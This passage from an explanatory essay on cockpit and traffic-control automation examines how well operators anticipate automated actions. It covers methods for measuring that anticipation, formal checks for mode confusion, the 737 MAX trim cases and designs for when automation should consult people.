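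The sample is also limited to accidents. It excludes drivers who intervened in time, so nobody can calculate a PFtC from these records. In some of the 13 accidents without usable data, the driver never intervened, so the time on procedure was in effect unlimited. Leaving out these 13 accidents removes some of the slowest responses.

Even so, the distinction between the two groups is useful. Drivers who braked too gently needed better training or automatic help with the brakes. For those who had no time after the hazard appeared, braking would have avoided it only if they had already slowed down, and they had no reason to do that unless they expected trouble.

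### Should the machine act instead?

If people can't respond in time, the obvious alternative is to let the machine act. The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki analysed this choice in 1999. In his model, the automation should have control only when a person cannot respond effectively in the time available. Inagaki considered both time and the accuracy of decisions, whereas a related analysis by Sheridan and Parasuraman in 2000 compared people and automation only by accuracy.

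One of Inagaki's cases is an engine failure during takeoff, just before the aircraft reaches the speed at which it is too late to abort safely. Suppose the aircraft gains 4 knots a second. If the engine fails 40 knots below that speed, the pilot has ten seconds to decide whether to stop. If it fails 8 knots below, the pilot has two. The decision is the same in both cases, but his argument may imply that the pilot should make it in the first and the machine in the second.

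Suppose an operator who responds in time is right in 99 per cent of cases, while the machine always responds in time but is right in 95 per cent. If a late response is as bad as a wrong one, the operator's chance of success is 0.99 × (1 − PFtC), which is higher than the machine's as long as the PFtC is below about 4 per cent.

Without anticipation, the PFtC is 13 per cent and the operator succeeds in 86 per cent of cases, so the machine should have control. With anticipation, the PFtC falls to 1.3 per cent and the operator succeeds in 98 per cent of cases, so the operator should keep control. Who should act may therefore depend on how well the operator can predict the automation, and a better display could justify leaving a decision with a person.

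It is hard to know how accurate the machine will be in the situation that matters. A system may be right in 95 per cent of all cases but, like MCAS, almost always wrong when a particular sensor fails. Its average accuracy is then a poor basis for giving it control. It also helps if the operator knows in advance when the machine will take over. Otherwise the pilot may continue the takeoff just as the automation begins to brake.

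To compare such arrangements, designers need to see who does what and when. Jonas Lundberg and Björn Johansson developed a notation for this as part of their Joint Control Framework. It resembles a musical score, with time running from left to right, and shows when people and machines perceive, decide or act. A diagram can show whether a machine announces its action and waits for a veto, or acts first and informs the operator afterwards. It can also show a gap in which the machine has stopped controlling something and the operator has not yet noticed, as on Asiana 214. Designers still have to measure or estimate the times themselves.

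### When to decide

Operators also influence how long a procedure takes, because they choose how long to look before they act. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, review research on this choice, mainly for teams of people and machines in fields such as disaster response and defence. In one family of models, people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decide. Time pressure can lower the threshold, which makes decisions faster but less accurate. In a changing situation, people must also keep judging whether more information would improve the decision or just delay it.

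In the worked example, if an operator who doesn't anticipate the automation takes two more seconds to be sure, the average time on procedure rises from 8 seconds to 10, and the PFtC from 13 to 29 per cent. For the wait to be worthwhile, an operator whose first judgement is right 80 per cent of the time would have to be right almost 98 per cent of the time after it. For an operator who has anticipated the action, two more seconds raise the PFtC only from 1.3 to 4.8 per cent, and accuracy need only improve from 80 to 83 per cent, so anticipating the automation also gives operators time to check their first judgement.

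Neerincx and colleagues conclude that meaningful human control depends on who makes decisions, when they make them, and how much time they have for an informed judgement. They recommend planning when people should supervise, step in or take over. Their first guideline is anticipation, which they would support with timely communication within the team and forecasts of how the situation may develop. They based the guidelines on existing research and two expert workshops, but did not test whether teams that follow them make better decisions.

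Their advice on who should handle urgent tasks seems to contradict Inagaki's. They describe people attending to time-critical tasks while machines take care of routine ones, and cite a study that found considerable efficiency gains from adapting the division of work in a command centre. The two positions are compatible if "urgent" means something different in each. A disaster response team may have minutes to decide, which is enough for a person to contribute judgement that the machine lacks, whereas a pilot whose engine fails just before the point of no return has a second or two.

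A wrong prediction can also slow an operator down. An operator who has prepared for one action and sees another must first give up the expected explanation, as Curry's pilot was slow to do with the airspeed indicator. If this adds two seconds to the original eight, the PFtC is again 29 per cent, more than twice what it would be with no prediction. With these numbers, operators as a group do better by relying on predictions only if the predictions are right at least 56 per cent of the time.

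## How can anticipation be tested with people?

In the worked example, operators who saw an action coming saved four seconds and were late a tenth as often. To find out whether real operators have that advantage, researchers must measure prediction lead time, which is how long before an automated action the operator correctly expects it. They can't observe an expectation directly, so they infer it from the operator's answers, glances or actions.

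Most of the methods come from research on situation awareness, which is usually defined, following the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Wiener's third question is about projection. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 earlier reviews, counts 38 tools for measuring it. In some, operators rate their own awareness, and these ratings mostly don't match their results on tests of what they know. The ratings seem to measure confidence, much like the surveys that asked pilots whether they always knew the active mode.

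### Freezing the simulation

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. Experimenters first work out what an operator needs to know during the task and write questions about it. They then freeze the simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask some of the questions, such as which mode is active and which will come next. They score the answers by comparing them with those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation.

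*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends at least two or three freezes per scenario, at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. The paper advises against combining the scores for perception, understanding and projection, because a pilot who reads every label correctly but predicts nothing could still get a respectable total.

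SAGAT measures whether a pilot's prediction is correct, but gives only a rough idea of its lead time. The displays are blank during the freeze, so pilots can't look up the answer, but they may have up to two minutes to work it out from memory. If the freeze comes 10 seconds before a mode change and the pilot predicts the change, the lead time appears to be at least 10 seconds, even though the pilot may have taken longer to make the prediction than the few seconds available in flight.

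Random freezes also miss most mode changes. In the fast climb of the level-off example, the mode changes 8 seconds after the altitude tone. A freeze at a random moment in a three-minute period has about a 4 per cent chance of falling within those 8 seconds. To test a particular change, experimenters have to plan a freeze for it and hide that freeze among others.

SAGAT has more evidence behind it than any other method. Endsley reviewed 152 studies that should have found a difference in awareness, for example between two displays, and SAGAT detected it in 85.5 per cent of them. It did so in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used the method as intended. However, the evidence for its validity comes mostly from reviews by Endsley, who invented it. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) object in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that selecting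 results by statistical significance exaggerates the effects.

A test that can distinguish two displays may still predict poorly how well a person will do the job. In one experiment, participants watched a set of dials and reported when a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and they wrote down the state of the dials. Their scores on these written answers were low and only weakly related to how many crossings they detected. Their glances predicted detection much better, with a correlation of 0.78 between how many of the dials they looked at during the crossings and how many crossings they detected. But this task favoured eye movements, because participants only had to look at the right dial at the right moment, without predicting anything. Across 87 studies of many kinds, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) found a moderate association between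 awareness and task performance.

### Asking while the work continues

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), operators answer questions while the simulation keeps running and the displays stay on. A tone and a "ready" prompt announce each question, and the operator accepts it when the workload allows. The software records the answer and how long it took. A fast answer suggests the operator already had the information in mind, a slower one suggests they knew where to find it, and a very slow one suggests they had to search for it.

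In a simulated air traffic control task at California State University, Long Beach, 17 student controllers managed traffic in four 40-minute scenarios and answered a question every three minutes. Some questions concerned events that required action within a minute. The students answered about 80 per cent correctly. A camera beside the questions took ten pictures a second to record whether they looked at the radar display. For correct answers, they looked at it for 2.8 to 5.8 seconds on average, depending on the type of question.

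So an operator may answer correctly without having known the answer before being asked. In the fast level-off, 5.8 seconds would take up most of the time between the tone and the mode change. SPAM measures whether the answer is correct and how long it takes. Experimenters can also calculate a lead time by recording how long after the answer the mode changes, but this is not part of the usual score.

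Operators can also put off a SPAM question until they are less busy, so the test may miss the moments when they are most likely to lose track of the situation. In Endsley's review, SPAM detected expected differences in only 64 per cent of cases. Its questions harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for such effects found any.

### Do the questions change what people anticipate?

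Sarter and Woods, who had relied on questions in their 737 study, warned in 1995 that questions can act as cues. A pilot who is asked about the next mode will look at the FMA and may check it more often for the rest of the flight.

The thesis *Cognitive factors mediating situation awareness* tested how freezing a driving task to ask questions, as SAGAT does, affects people's ability to anticipate hazards. The interruption made participants worse at anticipating hazards, but the questions made them better by revealing what the task was about. The two effects seemed to cancel out. SAGAT may therefore have changed what participants paid attention to even in studies that found no overall effect on performance.

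*The effects of brief visual interruption tasks on drivers' ability to resume* (2016) compared a two-second task that took drivers' eyes off a hazard with a two-second obstruction that hid it. Drivers were worse at anticipating the hazard after the task than after the obstruction. If the same applies in a cockpit, answering the question would impair pilots' anticipation more than losing sight of the displays would. Experimenters can check for such effects by having a second group of pilots fly the same scenario without questions and comparing the two groups' actions.

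### Where pilots look before a mode change

Eye tracking can test anticipation without asking the pilot questions. Researchers divide the cockpit into areas, such as the flight mode annunciator (FMA), the mode panel and the altimeter, and record when and for how long a pilot looks at each. Total time spent looking at an area is a poor measure of anticipation, because a pilot may look at the FMA often but not during the ten seconds that matter.

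*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) describes measures that preserve the timing of glances, such as whether a pilot looks at a label after a particular event, or how long the pilot goes without looking at an area. For the level-off, researchers could record the time between the pilot's last look at the armed label and the mode change.

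This would show how far ahead of a change pilots look at the display, but not how far ahead they predict the change. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots may look straight at a display while thinking about a holiday or listening to a complicated instruction. Pilots may also fail to see a value they don't expect. Conversely, they can notice changes from the corner of the eye, and some may not need to look because they remember arming the altitude mode.

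### Staging a surprise

Experimenters can also set up the automation so that it will not do what the pilots should expect, and see which pilots prevent the problem. They choose a situation with a visible cue and a natural deadline, and record when the cue appears, when the pilot first looks at it and when the pilot corrects the automation. Afterwards, they test whether the pilot understands the mode involved.

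A Boeing 747-400 study took this approach. Mumaw presented it in 2000, before his team had analysed the data, and Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the results in 2007. Mumaw and Billman describe one case, in which the experimenters put the cruising aircraft into VNAV ALT, a mode that would not start the descent at the planned point. The pilots had to restore VNAV PTH, which would follow the planned descent, before that point.

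Only four of the 20 pilots changed the mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the label but did not change the mode, so researchers using only eye tracking might have counted them as aware of the problem. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

Mumaw and Billman suggest that taking the right action may be the "gold standard" test of anticipation, because the pilot must normally have seen the cue, understood it and foreseen its effect. The action also gives a minimum lead time, such as two minutes if the pilot restores the mode two minutes before the descent. But some pilots might restore the usual mode out of habit, without knowing what the other mode would do. The team therefore also asked pilots how each VNAV mode behaves.

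If a pilot acts only after the aircraft has failed to descend, the test measures a reaction. The same is true of experiments in which an automated car asks the driver to take over and timing starts at the request. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about 7 seconds to regain awareness of the situation. That finding helps a designer decide how much warning to give, but it doesn't show whether drivers can foresee the request.

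### A test for the level-off

A test of the level-off can combine these methods. Experimenters begin by listing what the automation may do next:

- change from vertical speed to altitude capture, 600 feet below the target in the fast climb or 150 feet below it in the slow one;
- change from capture to altitude hold at the target;
- leave capture because the pilot has made a new input;
- climb through the target because nobody armed the altitude mode.

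They then decide what the pilot needs the prediction for, because this determines the last moment an answer is useful. Suppose the controller may assign a higher altitude late in the climb. The pilot has to set the new altitude before capture begins, or the aircraft may level off at the old one, as Curry's observer saw on at least four flights. If setting the altitude takes 5 seconds, the pilot needs the answer at least 5 seconds before capture.

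In the fast climb, the aircraft is then 850 feet below the target, 3 seconds after the 1,000-foot tone. In the slow climb, it is 275 feet below, 29 seconds after the tone. A pilot who answers 6 seconds after the tone would be too late in the fast climb but have 23 seconds to spare in the slow one.

In most climbs, the experimenter asks once what the aircraft will do next and how soon. The question comes 30, 20, 15 or 10 seconds before capture, in random order across climbs. The displays stay on, and the pilot can't postpone the question. The experimenter doesn't ask twice in the same climb because the first question would make the second easier.

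The question is about the aircraft's behaviour because a pilot may correctly predict the name of a mode and still be wrong about what the aircraft will do. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes a Boeing 737-800 that stalled on approach to Amsterdam in 2009. The autothrottle used the same label for two behaviours. The crew would have expected one of them, but the other was active and gave too little thrust.

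In some climbs, the experimenters leave the altitude mode unarmed, so the right answer is that the aircraft will not level off. Otherwise pilots could get full marks by always answering "capture". In other climbs, the experimenters ask no questions, and the controller assigns the higher altitude 12 seconds before capture. They then record whether the pilot sets it in time, to check the effect of the questions.

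An answer counts as a success only if it is right and comes at least 5 seconds before capture. The experimenters score the pilot's time estimate separately, because a pilot who names the right mode but expects it half a minute late may still act too late. The table shows invented results for two groups, each with 100 climbs in which the question came 10 seconds before capture.

| | Group A | Group B |
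|---|---|---|
| Right answers before capture | 95 | 80 |
| Median lead time of the right answers | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Right answers at least 5 seconds before capture | 38 | 76 |

Group A gives more right answers, but most come too late to be useful. Its pilots may know the rules well but have to look up the mode, the target and the rate of climb before they can apply them. Group B makes more mistakes, yet gives twice as many useful answers. Training in how the modes work might help Group B, while Group A probably needs a display that lets pilots read the answer faster.

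Asking the question at different times also helps experimenters estimate how early pilots form their expectations. If 40 per cent answer correctly 30 seconds before capture and 80 per cent do so 15 seconds before, roughly another 40 per cent of pilots become able to answer between those two times. This assumes that pilots who know the answer don't forget it.

In the climbs where the altitude mode is not armed, a pilot who arms it before capture should have begun has anticipated the problem. A pilot who notices 5 seconds after that point has only reacted, and with 350 feet left instead of 600, has to slow the climb about 1.7 times as hard to stop at the target altitude.

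### The problem of rare failures

Such a test can find common failures but can hardly show that failures are rare. If each run has a probability *p* of failure and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 0.1 per cent, this probability must be no more than 5 per cent when *p* is exactly 0.1 per cent:

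0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

This is where the figure of 3,000 successful trials in a row comes from. If one trial fails, the experimenters need about 4,740 in total. Even a design with a true failure rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, has a 78 per cent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials.

The runs also have to be independent. Twenty pilots could fly 150 runs each, but a pilot who misunderstands a mode is likely to fail repeatedly, and most pilots will learn over repeated runs what the test is about. With a correlation of just 0.1 between runs by the same pilot, 3,000 runs provide roughly as much information as 190 independent ones. A staged surprise works properly only once per pilot, so 3,000 independent runs would require 3,000 pilots. Even Mauro's questionnaire, which needed no simulator, had only 202 pilots.

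A failure with a probability of one in a thousand per operation or flight hour counts as "frequent" on an aviation risk scale that Feary and Roth reproduce. An "extremely improbable" event has a probability below one in a billion, and demonstrating that would take about 3 billion runs.

The failure rate also depends on which situations the experimenters choose. Feary and Roth argue that the greatest risks probably come from combinations of factors. In the Amsterdam accident, the captain's radio altimeter had failed and was sending false readings to the autothrottle, the label looked normal, and the first officer was still in training. The crew knew about the altimeter but not how it would affect the autothrottle. Designers who dismiss each factor separately as harmless will never test them together, so Feary and Roth want them to search for dangerous combinations before ruling any factor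 out.

But the number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. For the level-off, experimenters could vary the rate of climb, whether the altitude mode is armed, whether the controller changes the altitude, whether a radio call interrupts the pilot, and whether the altimeter works. With two options for each, these five factors give 32 combinations. Ten factors would give 1,024, far too many for a few dozen pilots to fly.

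### What simulated operators can add

Feary and Roth suggest that designers use computer models to choose which risks to test with people, rather than to calculate the final risk. One of their examples, Work Models that Compute, simulates people and automation together with their surroundings. Another kind of model predicts which strategies people will adopt, given assumptions about how they process information, their goals and their experience. Designers could use such models to run through all 1,024 combinations and find those that leave the pilot the least time.

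Like the simulated procedures, these models leave out any misunderstanding that their designers did not think of. If the designers assume that pilots understand VNAV ALT, every simulated pilot who reads the label will correct the mode, unlike the nine real pilots who looked at it and did nothing.

Designers can reduce this problem by putting measurements from real pilots into the model. Suppose a useful prediction lowers the probability of a late response from 13 to 1.3 per cent, as in the worked example. Group A, with useful answers in 38 per cent of climbs, would respond too late in 8.6 per cent of cases, and Group B in 4.1 per cent. But with only 100 climbs, Group B's true share of useful answers could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 83 per cent, so its rate of late responses could be about 3 to 5 per cent. A million simulated runs would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty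 comes from the measurements.

### Raising the difficulty

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) write in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has tended to focus on the technology's performance and reliability, and to neglect how it works together with its operators.

In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, an Ohio State University page that offers the method for commercial use, Morey and Rayo propose testing people and machines together while making the task progressively harder. They want to use the results, plotted as curves called Joint Performance Graphs, to predict what will happen in untested situations. Their laboratory has begun to use the method in healthcare and intelligence analysis, and the university also lists cockpit automation as a possible application.

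Measures of joint performance do not necessarily include lead time. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) names five functions that a team of people and machines needs at a minimum: event detection, sensemaking, adaptability, perspective-shifting and coordination. Anticipation is not a separate item on this list, so testers interested in it have to measure it specifically.

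The level-off illustrates what they could learn. Suppose a pilot relies on the 1,000-foot tone and always answers correctly as soon as it sounds. Under the same capture rule, the lead time is 34 seconds at 1,500 feet a minute, 22 at 2,000, 14 at 2,500 and 8 at 3,000, so the pilot meets a deadline of 5 seconds before capture at all four rates. But at 3,500 feet a minute the lead time is only 3 seconds, and at 4,000 the tone sounds a second after the mode has changed.

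Testers who stopped at 3,000 feet a minute and recorded only whether the answers were right would see a perfect score at every rate of climb they tested. If they also plotted the lead time, they would see it shrinking and could predict the failure, because lead time changes smoothly with the rate of climb. They could not have used the plot to predict an abrupt change such as the 737's switch to level change mode.

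## What must the interface show for the question to have an answer?

Pilots can predict what the automation will do next only if the cockpit gives them enough information. Designers can check this before any pilot flies the aircraft by comparing what the automation can do with what the display shows.

### When a display allows prediction

The automation is always in some internal state *s*. An event *e*, such as reaching a certain altitude or a pilot turning a knob, takes it to a next state, written δ(*s*, *e*). The display shows λ(*s*). Two states *s* and *t* look the same to the pilot if λ(*s*) = λ(*t*). To predict the next display from the present one, the pilot needs the same event to lead to states that again look the same:

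if λ(*s*) = λ(*t*), then λ(δ(*s*, *e*)) = λ(δ(*t*, *e*)) for every event *e*

If this fails for even one pair of states, two pilots can see the same display and the same event but get different results, and neither could have known from the display which result to expect.

Sherry and colleagues found a case of this in a modern autopilot. Its flight mode annunciator (FMA) showed the same thrust and vertical speed labels whether the aircraft would capture the assigned altitude or fly away from it. The table reduces the case to two states and one event.

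| Internal state | Label now | When the aircraft reaches the selected altitude | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, will level off | V/S | It levels off | HOLD |
| Climbing, won't level off | V/S | It keeps climbing | V/S |

A separate label for an armed altitude mode, like the white one in the level-off example, solves the problem by making the two climbs look different.

But one repair may make another necessary. Suppose the aircraft is flying level and the pilot selects a climb. The aircraft will level off at the newly set altitude if the pilot has set a higher one, and otherwise it will climb away from the old altitude. The two climbs now have different labels, but the FMA shows HOLD before both, so the two level states must also look different for the pilot to predict which climb will follow. They do if the display includes the altitude window on the control panel, but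 then the pilot has to read both instruments to make the prediction.

Designers can keep splitting states in this way until the condition holds everywhere, which gives them the smallest number of distinct displays that satisfies it. That number may still be large. Sherry and colleagues describe their autopilot's behaviour by five outputs, each with three or four possible values. Many of the 324 combinations are not allowed, but a separate label for each of the others could easily overwhelm pilots.

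The condition applies only to the display. A pilot who remembers arming the altitude mode can predict the level-off without a label, but one who wrongly remembers arming it will be just as confident in the wrong prediction.

On its own, the condition is also too easy to satisfy. A blank screen meets it, since every state looks the same before and after every event. Designers therefore also have to list what the operator needs to distinguish, such as whether the aircraft will level off, and make sure states that differ in these ways never look the same.

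### Comparing the machine with the pilot's model

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a method for finding such problems. It uses a model of the machine, a list of the distinctions the task requires, and a model of what the user believes, based on the display and the training material. The analyst starts both models in matching states, feeds them the same events and examines every pair of states they can reach together. The method finds three kinds of mismatch:

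- **The user believes the machine is in a different state.** The pilot expects a level-off, for example, but the altitude mode is not armed.
- **The machine makes a change that is missing from the user's model.** Turning the vertical speed wheel normally changes the rate of climb, but on the autopilot that Sherry and colleagues describe, it cancels the level-off if capture has begun.
- **The user expects a change that the machine won't make.** Six of the 20 pilots in the Boeing 737 study thought they could leave approach mode by pressing the approach button again.

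With 324 machine states and ten states in the user's model, there are at most 3,240 pairs. A computer can easily search them all, but there are far too many to try out with pilots in a simulator.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, automated this kind of comparison with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. If a state breaks a requirement, the program lists the events that led to it. Rushby's requirement was that the machine and the pilot's mental model must not diverge.

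He applied it to an altitude deviation that NASA's Everett Palmer had described in 1995. During a simulated airline flight, the crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and the altitude mode was armed. The autopilot switched to altitude capture on its own, and a tenth of a second later the captain turned the vertical speed wheel. This cancelled the capture, and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," but the mode had armed and started to capture.

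Even a very simple mental model is enough to reveal the problem. Suppose the pilot believes that once the altitude mode is armed, the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude, and that the wheel only changes how fast it gets there. This matches the machine's behaviour when the pilot sets the altitude, starts the climb and turns the wheel early. But if the pilot turns the wheel after capture begins, the pilot still expects the aircraft to level off when the machine is no longer set to do so. *Model Checking Interactor Specifications* (2001) modelled the interface in the same case to show that designers could catch such problems early.

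The result leaves designers to choose a remedy. They could make the autopilot ignore the wheel during capture, but a pilot who has just received clearance to a higher altitude may want to cancel the level-off. They could keep the altitude mode armed after the wheel moves, which would match the pilot's simple model but complicate the autopilot's logic. Or they could teach pilots the exception and rely on them to remember it during a busy climb.

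The search also depends on the mental model the analyst supplies. According to Rushby, human factors experts can suggest one, or analysts can derive it from training materials. Pilots may believe something else, so it would be safer to run the search with several models, including misunderstandings that researchers have found in simulators and questionnaires.

### Pulling back on the column of a 737 MAX

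*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, applies similar reasoning. It models a small part of the electric trim system, the cutout that stops the trim when the pilot pulls against it but doesn't work while MCAS is active.

Pulling back on the control column stops nose-down trim by the autopilot but has no effect on trim by MCAS. Barshi and colleagues point out that the pilot may not know which system is trimming and so can't predict whether pulling back will help. They call this apparent non-determinism because the system follows fixed rules, so its designers can predict what it will do, but it seems to the pilot to respond differently to the same action.

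They suggest a prominent mode display, an alert or better education. A pilot who has learned about MCAS knows that pulling back may not stop the trim, and can go straight to the trim switches. But the pilot still can't tell from a moving trim wheel which system is moving it. Removing that ambiguity requires changing the display or the system itself.

The Lion Air crew faced another ambiguity before MCAS acted. The 737 has separate sensors and computers for the captain's side and the first officer's. The crew received alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides. The captain's side was wrong, but the alerts look the same whichever side is wrong, and Barshi and colleagues note that the design leaves the crew to work out which to trust.

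The researchers built their model after both accidents, when they already knew which part of the aircraft to examine. It shows that the conflict is easy to see once someone has written the rules down, but it doesn't show that Boeing's engineers would have chosen to examine this small part of the trim system out of everything on the aircraft. The researchers argue that the method is equally usable during design.

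### Why a correct display may still be too late

A display that satisfies the condition makes an answer available, but the operator may still not find it in time. The captain Palmer describes turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed. No pilot can read a label, understand it and stop a hand movement in that time. Only an earlier prediction or a wheel that behaved differently would have helped.

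The fast climb in the level-off example has the same problem over a longer period, 8 seconds from the altitude tone to the mode change. A pilot who starts at the tone has to read the active mode, the armed mode, the selected altitude, the present altitude and the rate of climb. If each takes one second, 3 seconds remain to work out the answer. If the controller then assigns a higher altitude and the pilot needs 5 seconds to set it, the pilot is already 2 seconds late, even though the display is logically complete.

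Stress may slow this down. While the stick shaker was running on the Lion Air flight, the first officer didn't respond to the captain's request for the emergency steps he should have known by heart, and then had trouble finding the checklist. Barshi and colleagues consider these likely symptoms of stress and anxiety, which reduce working memory. They infer this from the accident report, but it is a good reason not to assume that a pilot in an emergency will reason through several instruments.

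Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe a mathematical proof as being about an appropriately scaled model of a system. This is a further limit, because the proof doesn't cover anything the analyst left out of the model, such as a sensor failure or a second pilot who changes a setting.

Some researchers have tried to include time in the analysis. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines an exhaustive search with a simulation of how events unfold, to find automation surprises early in design. The search can find a dangerous sequence of events that nobody thought of, and the simulation can then estimate how long the pilot would have to respond.

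### Displays that show the next action

Incident reports give some idea of what pilots miss. Trippe and Mauro searched reports that US airline crews filed in 2012 and found 234 in which the automation surprised the pilots. In 64 per cent of these, the aircraft's position or speed had changed substantially without the crew noticing. Air traffic control noticed before the pilots in 63 per cent of the cases where the aircraft went off course.

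The pilots' own errors in operating the automation triggered about two thirds of the surprises whose cause Trippe and Mauro could determine. In just over half of these, the pilots had been trying to follow an instruction from a controller. Often the automation did what they had programmed, but they thought they had programmed something else.

Trippe and Mauro therefore recommend displays that show both the programmed flight path and the predicted one. A vertical profile, for example, shows the path from the side. The line levels off at the selected altitude if the altitude mode is armed and continues upwards if it isn't. The pilot can see the error without knowing the rule that causes it. This should also save time, because the computer has already combined the mode, the target and the rate of climb.

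They did not test such a display, and we can't tell from their reports how many of the 234 surprises it would have prevented. Crews choose whether to report, so the percentages aren't rates for ordinary flights. A predicted path may also mislead pilots, because it is correct only if nobody changes anything and the sensors are right. A line based on a false altitude would look as convincing as a correct one, and a pilot who relied on it might stop checking the instruments that could reveal the error.

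In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, a 1998 NASA report, Feary and colleagues tested a redesigned FMA that described the aircraft's behaviour instead of naming control modes. Three groups of airline pilots flew a complete flight in a simulator. One group received no special preparation, another took a course on how the automation guides climbs and descents, and a third took the course and used the new display. The course improved performance, and adding the display improved it further. But no group used the display without the course, so the experiment can't show how much the display would help pilots who had not learned the logic behind it.

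Mercado and colleagues also studied transparency, meaning how much an automated system shows of its plans, reasoning and predicted results, in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants had to accept or reject a computer's plans for sending out unmanned vehicles. They made better choices when they could also see the reasoning and predicted results, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. Their trust in the system also rose, which helps only if people can still tell when the system is wrong.

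This is encouraging, but the participants were judging a plan that the computer showed them before it took effect. A pilot during a climb usually isn't shown the next action this way, and has to look for it while flying the aircraft and talking to a controller. The lack of extra workload in judging a plan may not carry over to the pilot's task.

### A tutor for the autopilot

Training can supply rules that the display leaves out. According to Trippe and Mauro, pilots need to know four things about each mode: what it controls, where it gets its data, where it gets its targets, and what it will do when it reaches a target. The fourth is a rule that pilots can use to answer Wiener's third question, "What will it do next?"

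Sherry and colleagues, who included Feary, built a web-based tutor to teach such rules. They derived its model from the autopilot software so that it would also be right about unusual cases. Pilots learn to use the FMA and other cues to recognise what the autopilot is doing, and they learn which knob or button will achieve what they want.

In one exercise, the aircraft is level at 5,000 feet after leaving Portland and the controller clears it to 6,000. The pilot chooses from four actions on the control panel, then predicts which labels will appear and what the autopilot will try to do. The right action is to set 6,000 feet and pull the altitude knob. Each exercise includes a prediction like this, and the tutor corrects mistakes immediately.

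At first, the tutor adds information that the cockpit lacks. A label on each control shows what it will do in the present situation, and changes when the situation changes. The altitude display also marks where capture will begin. On this autopilot, the aircraft levels off with a vertical acceleration of 0.03 g, or about 0.97 feet per second squared. The distance it needs is the square of the rate of climb divided by twice the acceleration:

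| Rate of climb | Approximate start of capture |
|---|---|
| 1,100 feet a minute | 170 feet below the target |
| 1,500 feet a minute | 320 feet below the target |
| 3,000 feet a minute | 1,290 feet below the target |

In a climb of 3,000 feet a minute, an alert 1,000 feet below the target would sound about 6 seconds after capture had begun. The mark on the display is a better cue because it moves as the rate of climb changes.

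The tutor gradually removes this help so that pilots get used to the real cockpit. They then have to remember what the display showed them. This may be hard, because one of the workbook's rules for turning the vertical speed wheel lists five conditions besides the pilot's goal, including the aircraft's speed, its height and whether it is close enough to the selected altitude for capture. It might be better to keep the mark in the cockpit, although every permanent addition competes for the pilot's attention.

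Sherry and colleagues planned an experiment to find out whether the tutor works. One group of airline pilots would learn from the usual manuals and the other from the tutor. The researchers would then test whether the pilots chose the right actions and correctly predicted the autopilot's behaviour in a simulated flight. This is the right comparison, but the paper describes only the plan, so its case for the tutor rests on the accuracy of the model and on general research about learning.

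### Choosing when to consult the operator

With a display, the operator has to look at the right moment. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose that the automation instead choose a suitable moment to consult the operator. The design, which they later renamed the Reduced Autonomy Workspace, is for highly autonomous systems that sometimes reach a limit on what they may decide alone. They developed it using Lundberg and Johansson's Joint Control Framework.

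Their example is an imagined air traffic control system. Two aircraft at the same altitude are going to pass less than 5 nautical miles apart, which is too close. The most efficient solution is to turn one slightly to the right, but this would bring it nearer to the neighbouring controller's airspace than the rules allow. A human controller could ask the neighbour for permission. The automation can't, so it has to consult its own controller or turn the aircraft left onto a longer route.

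The system works out the latest time an answer would still be useful and sets aside a fixed minimum period for the controller to respond. The controller can set how far in advance the system may raise a problem, since a very early question may concern a conflict that never develops. Between these limits, the system picks a moment when the controller is not too busy, which it can judge by eye tracking, for example.

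Suppose the system needs the answer by 10:05, the minimum period is one minute, and the controller accepts questions up to four minutes in advance. The system can then ask between 10:01 and 10:04. If it finds no suitable moment, it turns the aircraft left without asking.

The wording of the question also affects how long the controller needs to answer. If the system only prompted the controller to choose left or right, the controller would have to study the traffic first. Nylin and colleagues want it to show that the best solution would take the aircraft 1.7 miles closer to the neighbouring airspace than allowed, and that it has detected no conflicting traffic there, before requesting approval. The controller can then decide without reconstructing the whole problem.

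The fixed minimum makes the system's timing predictable, but one minute is enough only if controllers usually answer faster than that. If their answers took 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds and a normal distribution, about 9 per cent would be late. Here, a late answer means a longer flight. Nylin and colleagues restrict the design to such non-critical cases and leave urgent ones to alarms and backup systems. They worked through a scripted scenario in a simulator and report no trials with controllers, so the design's effect on workload and surprise is unknown.

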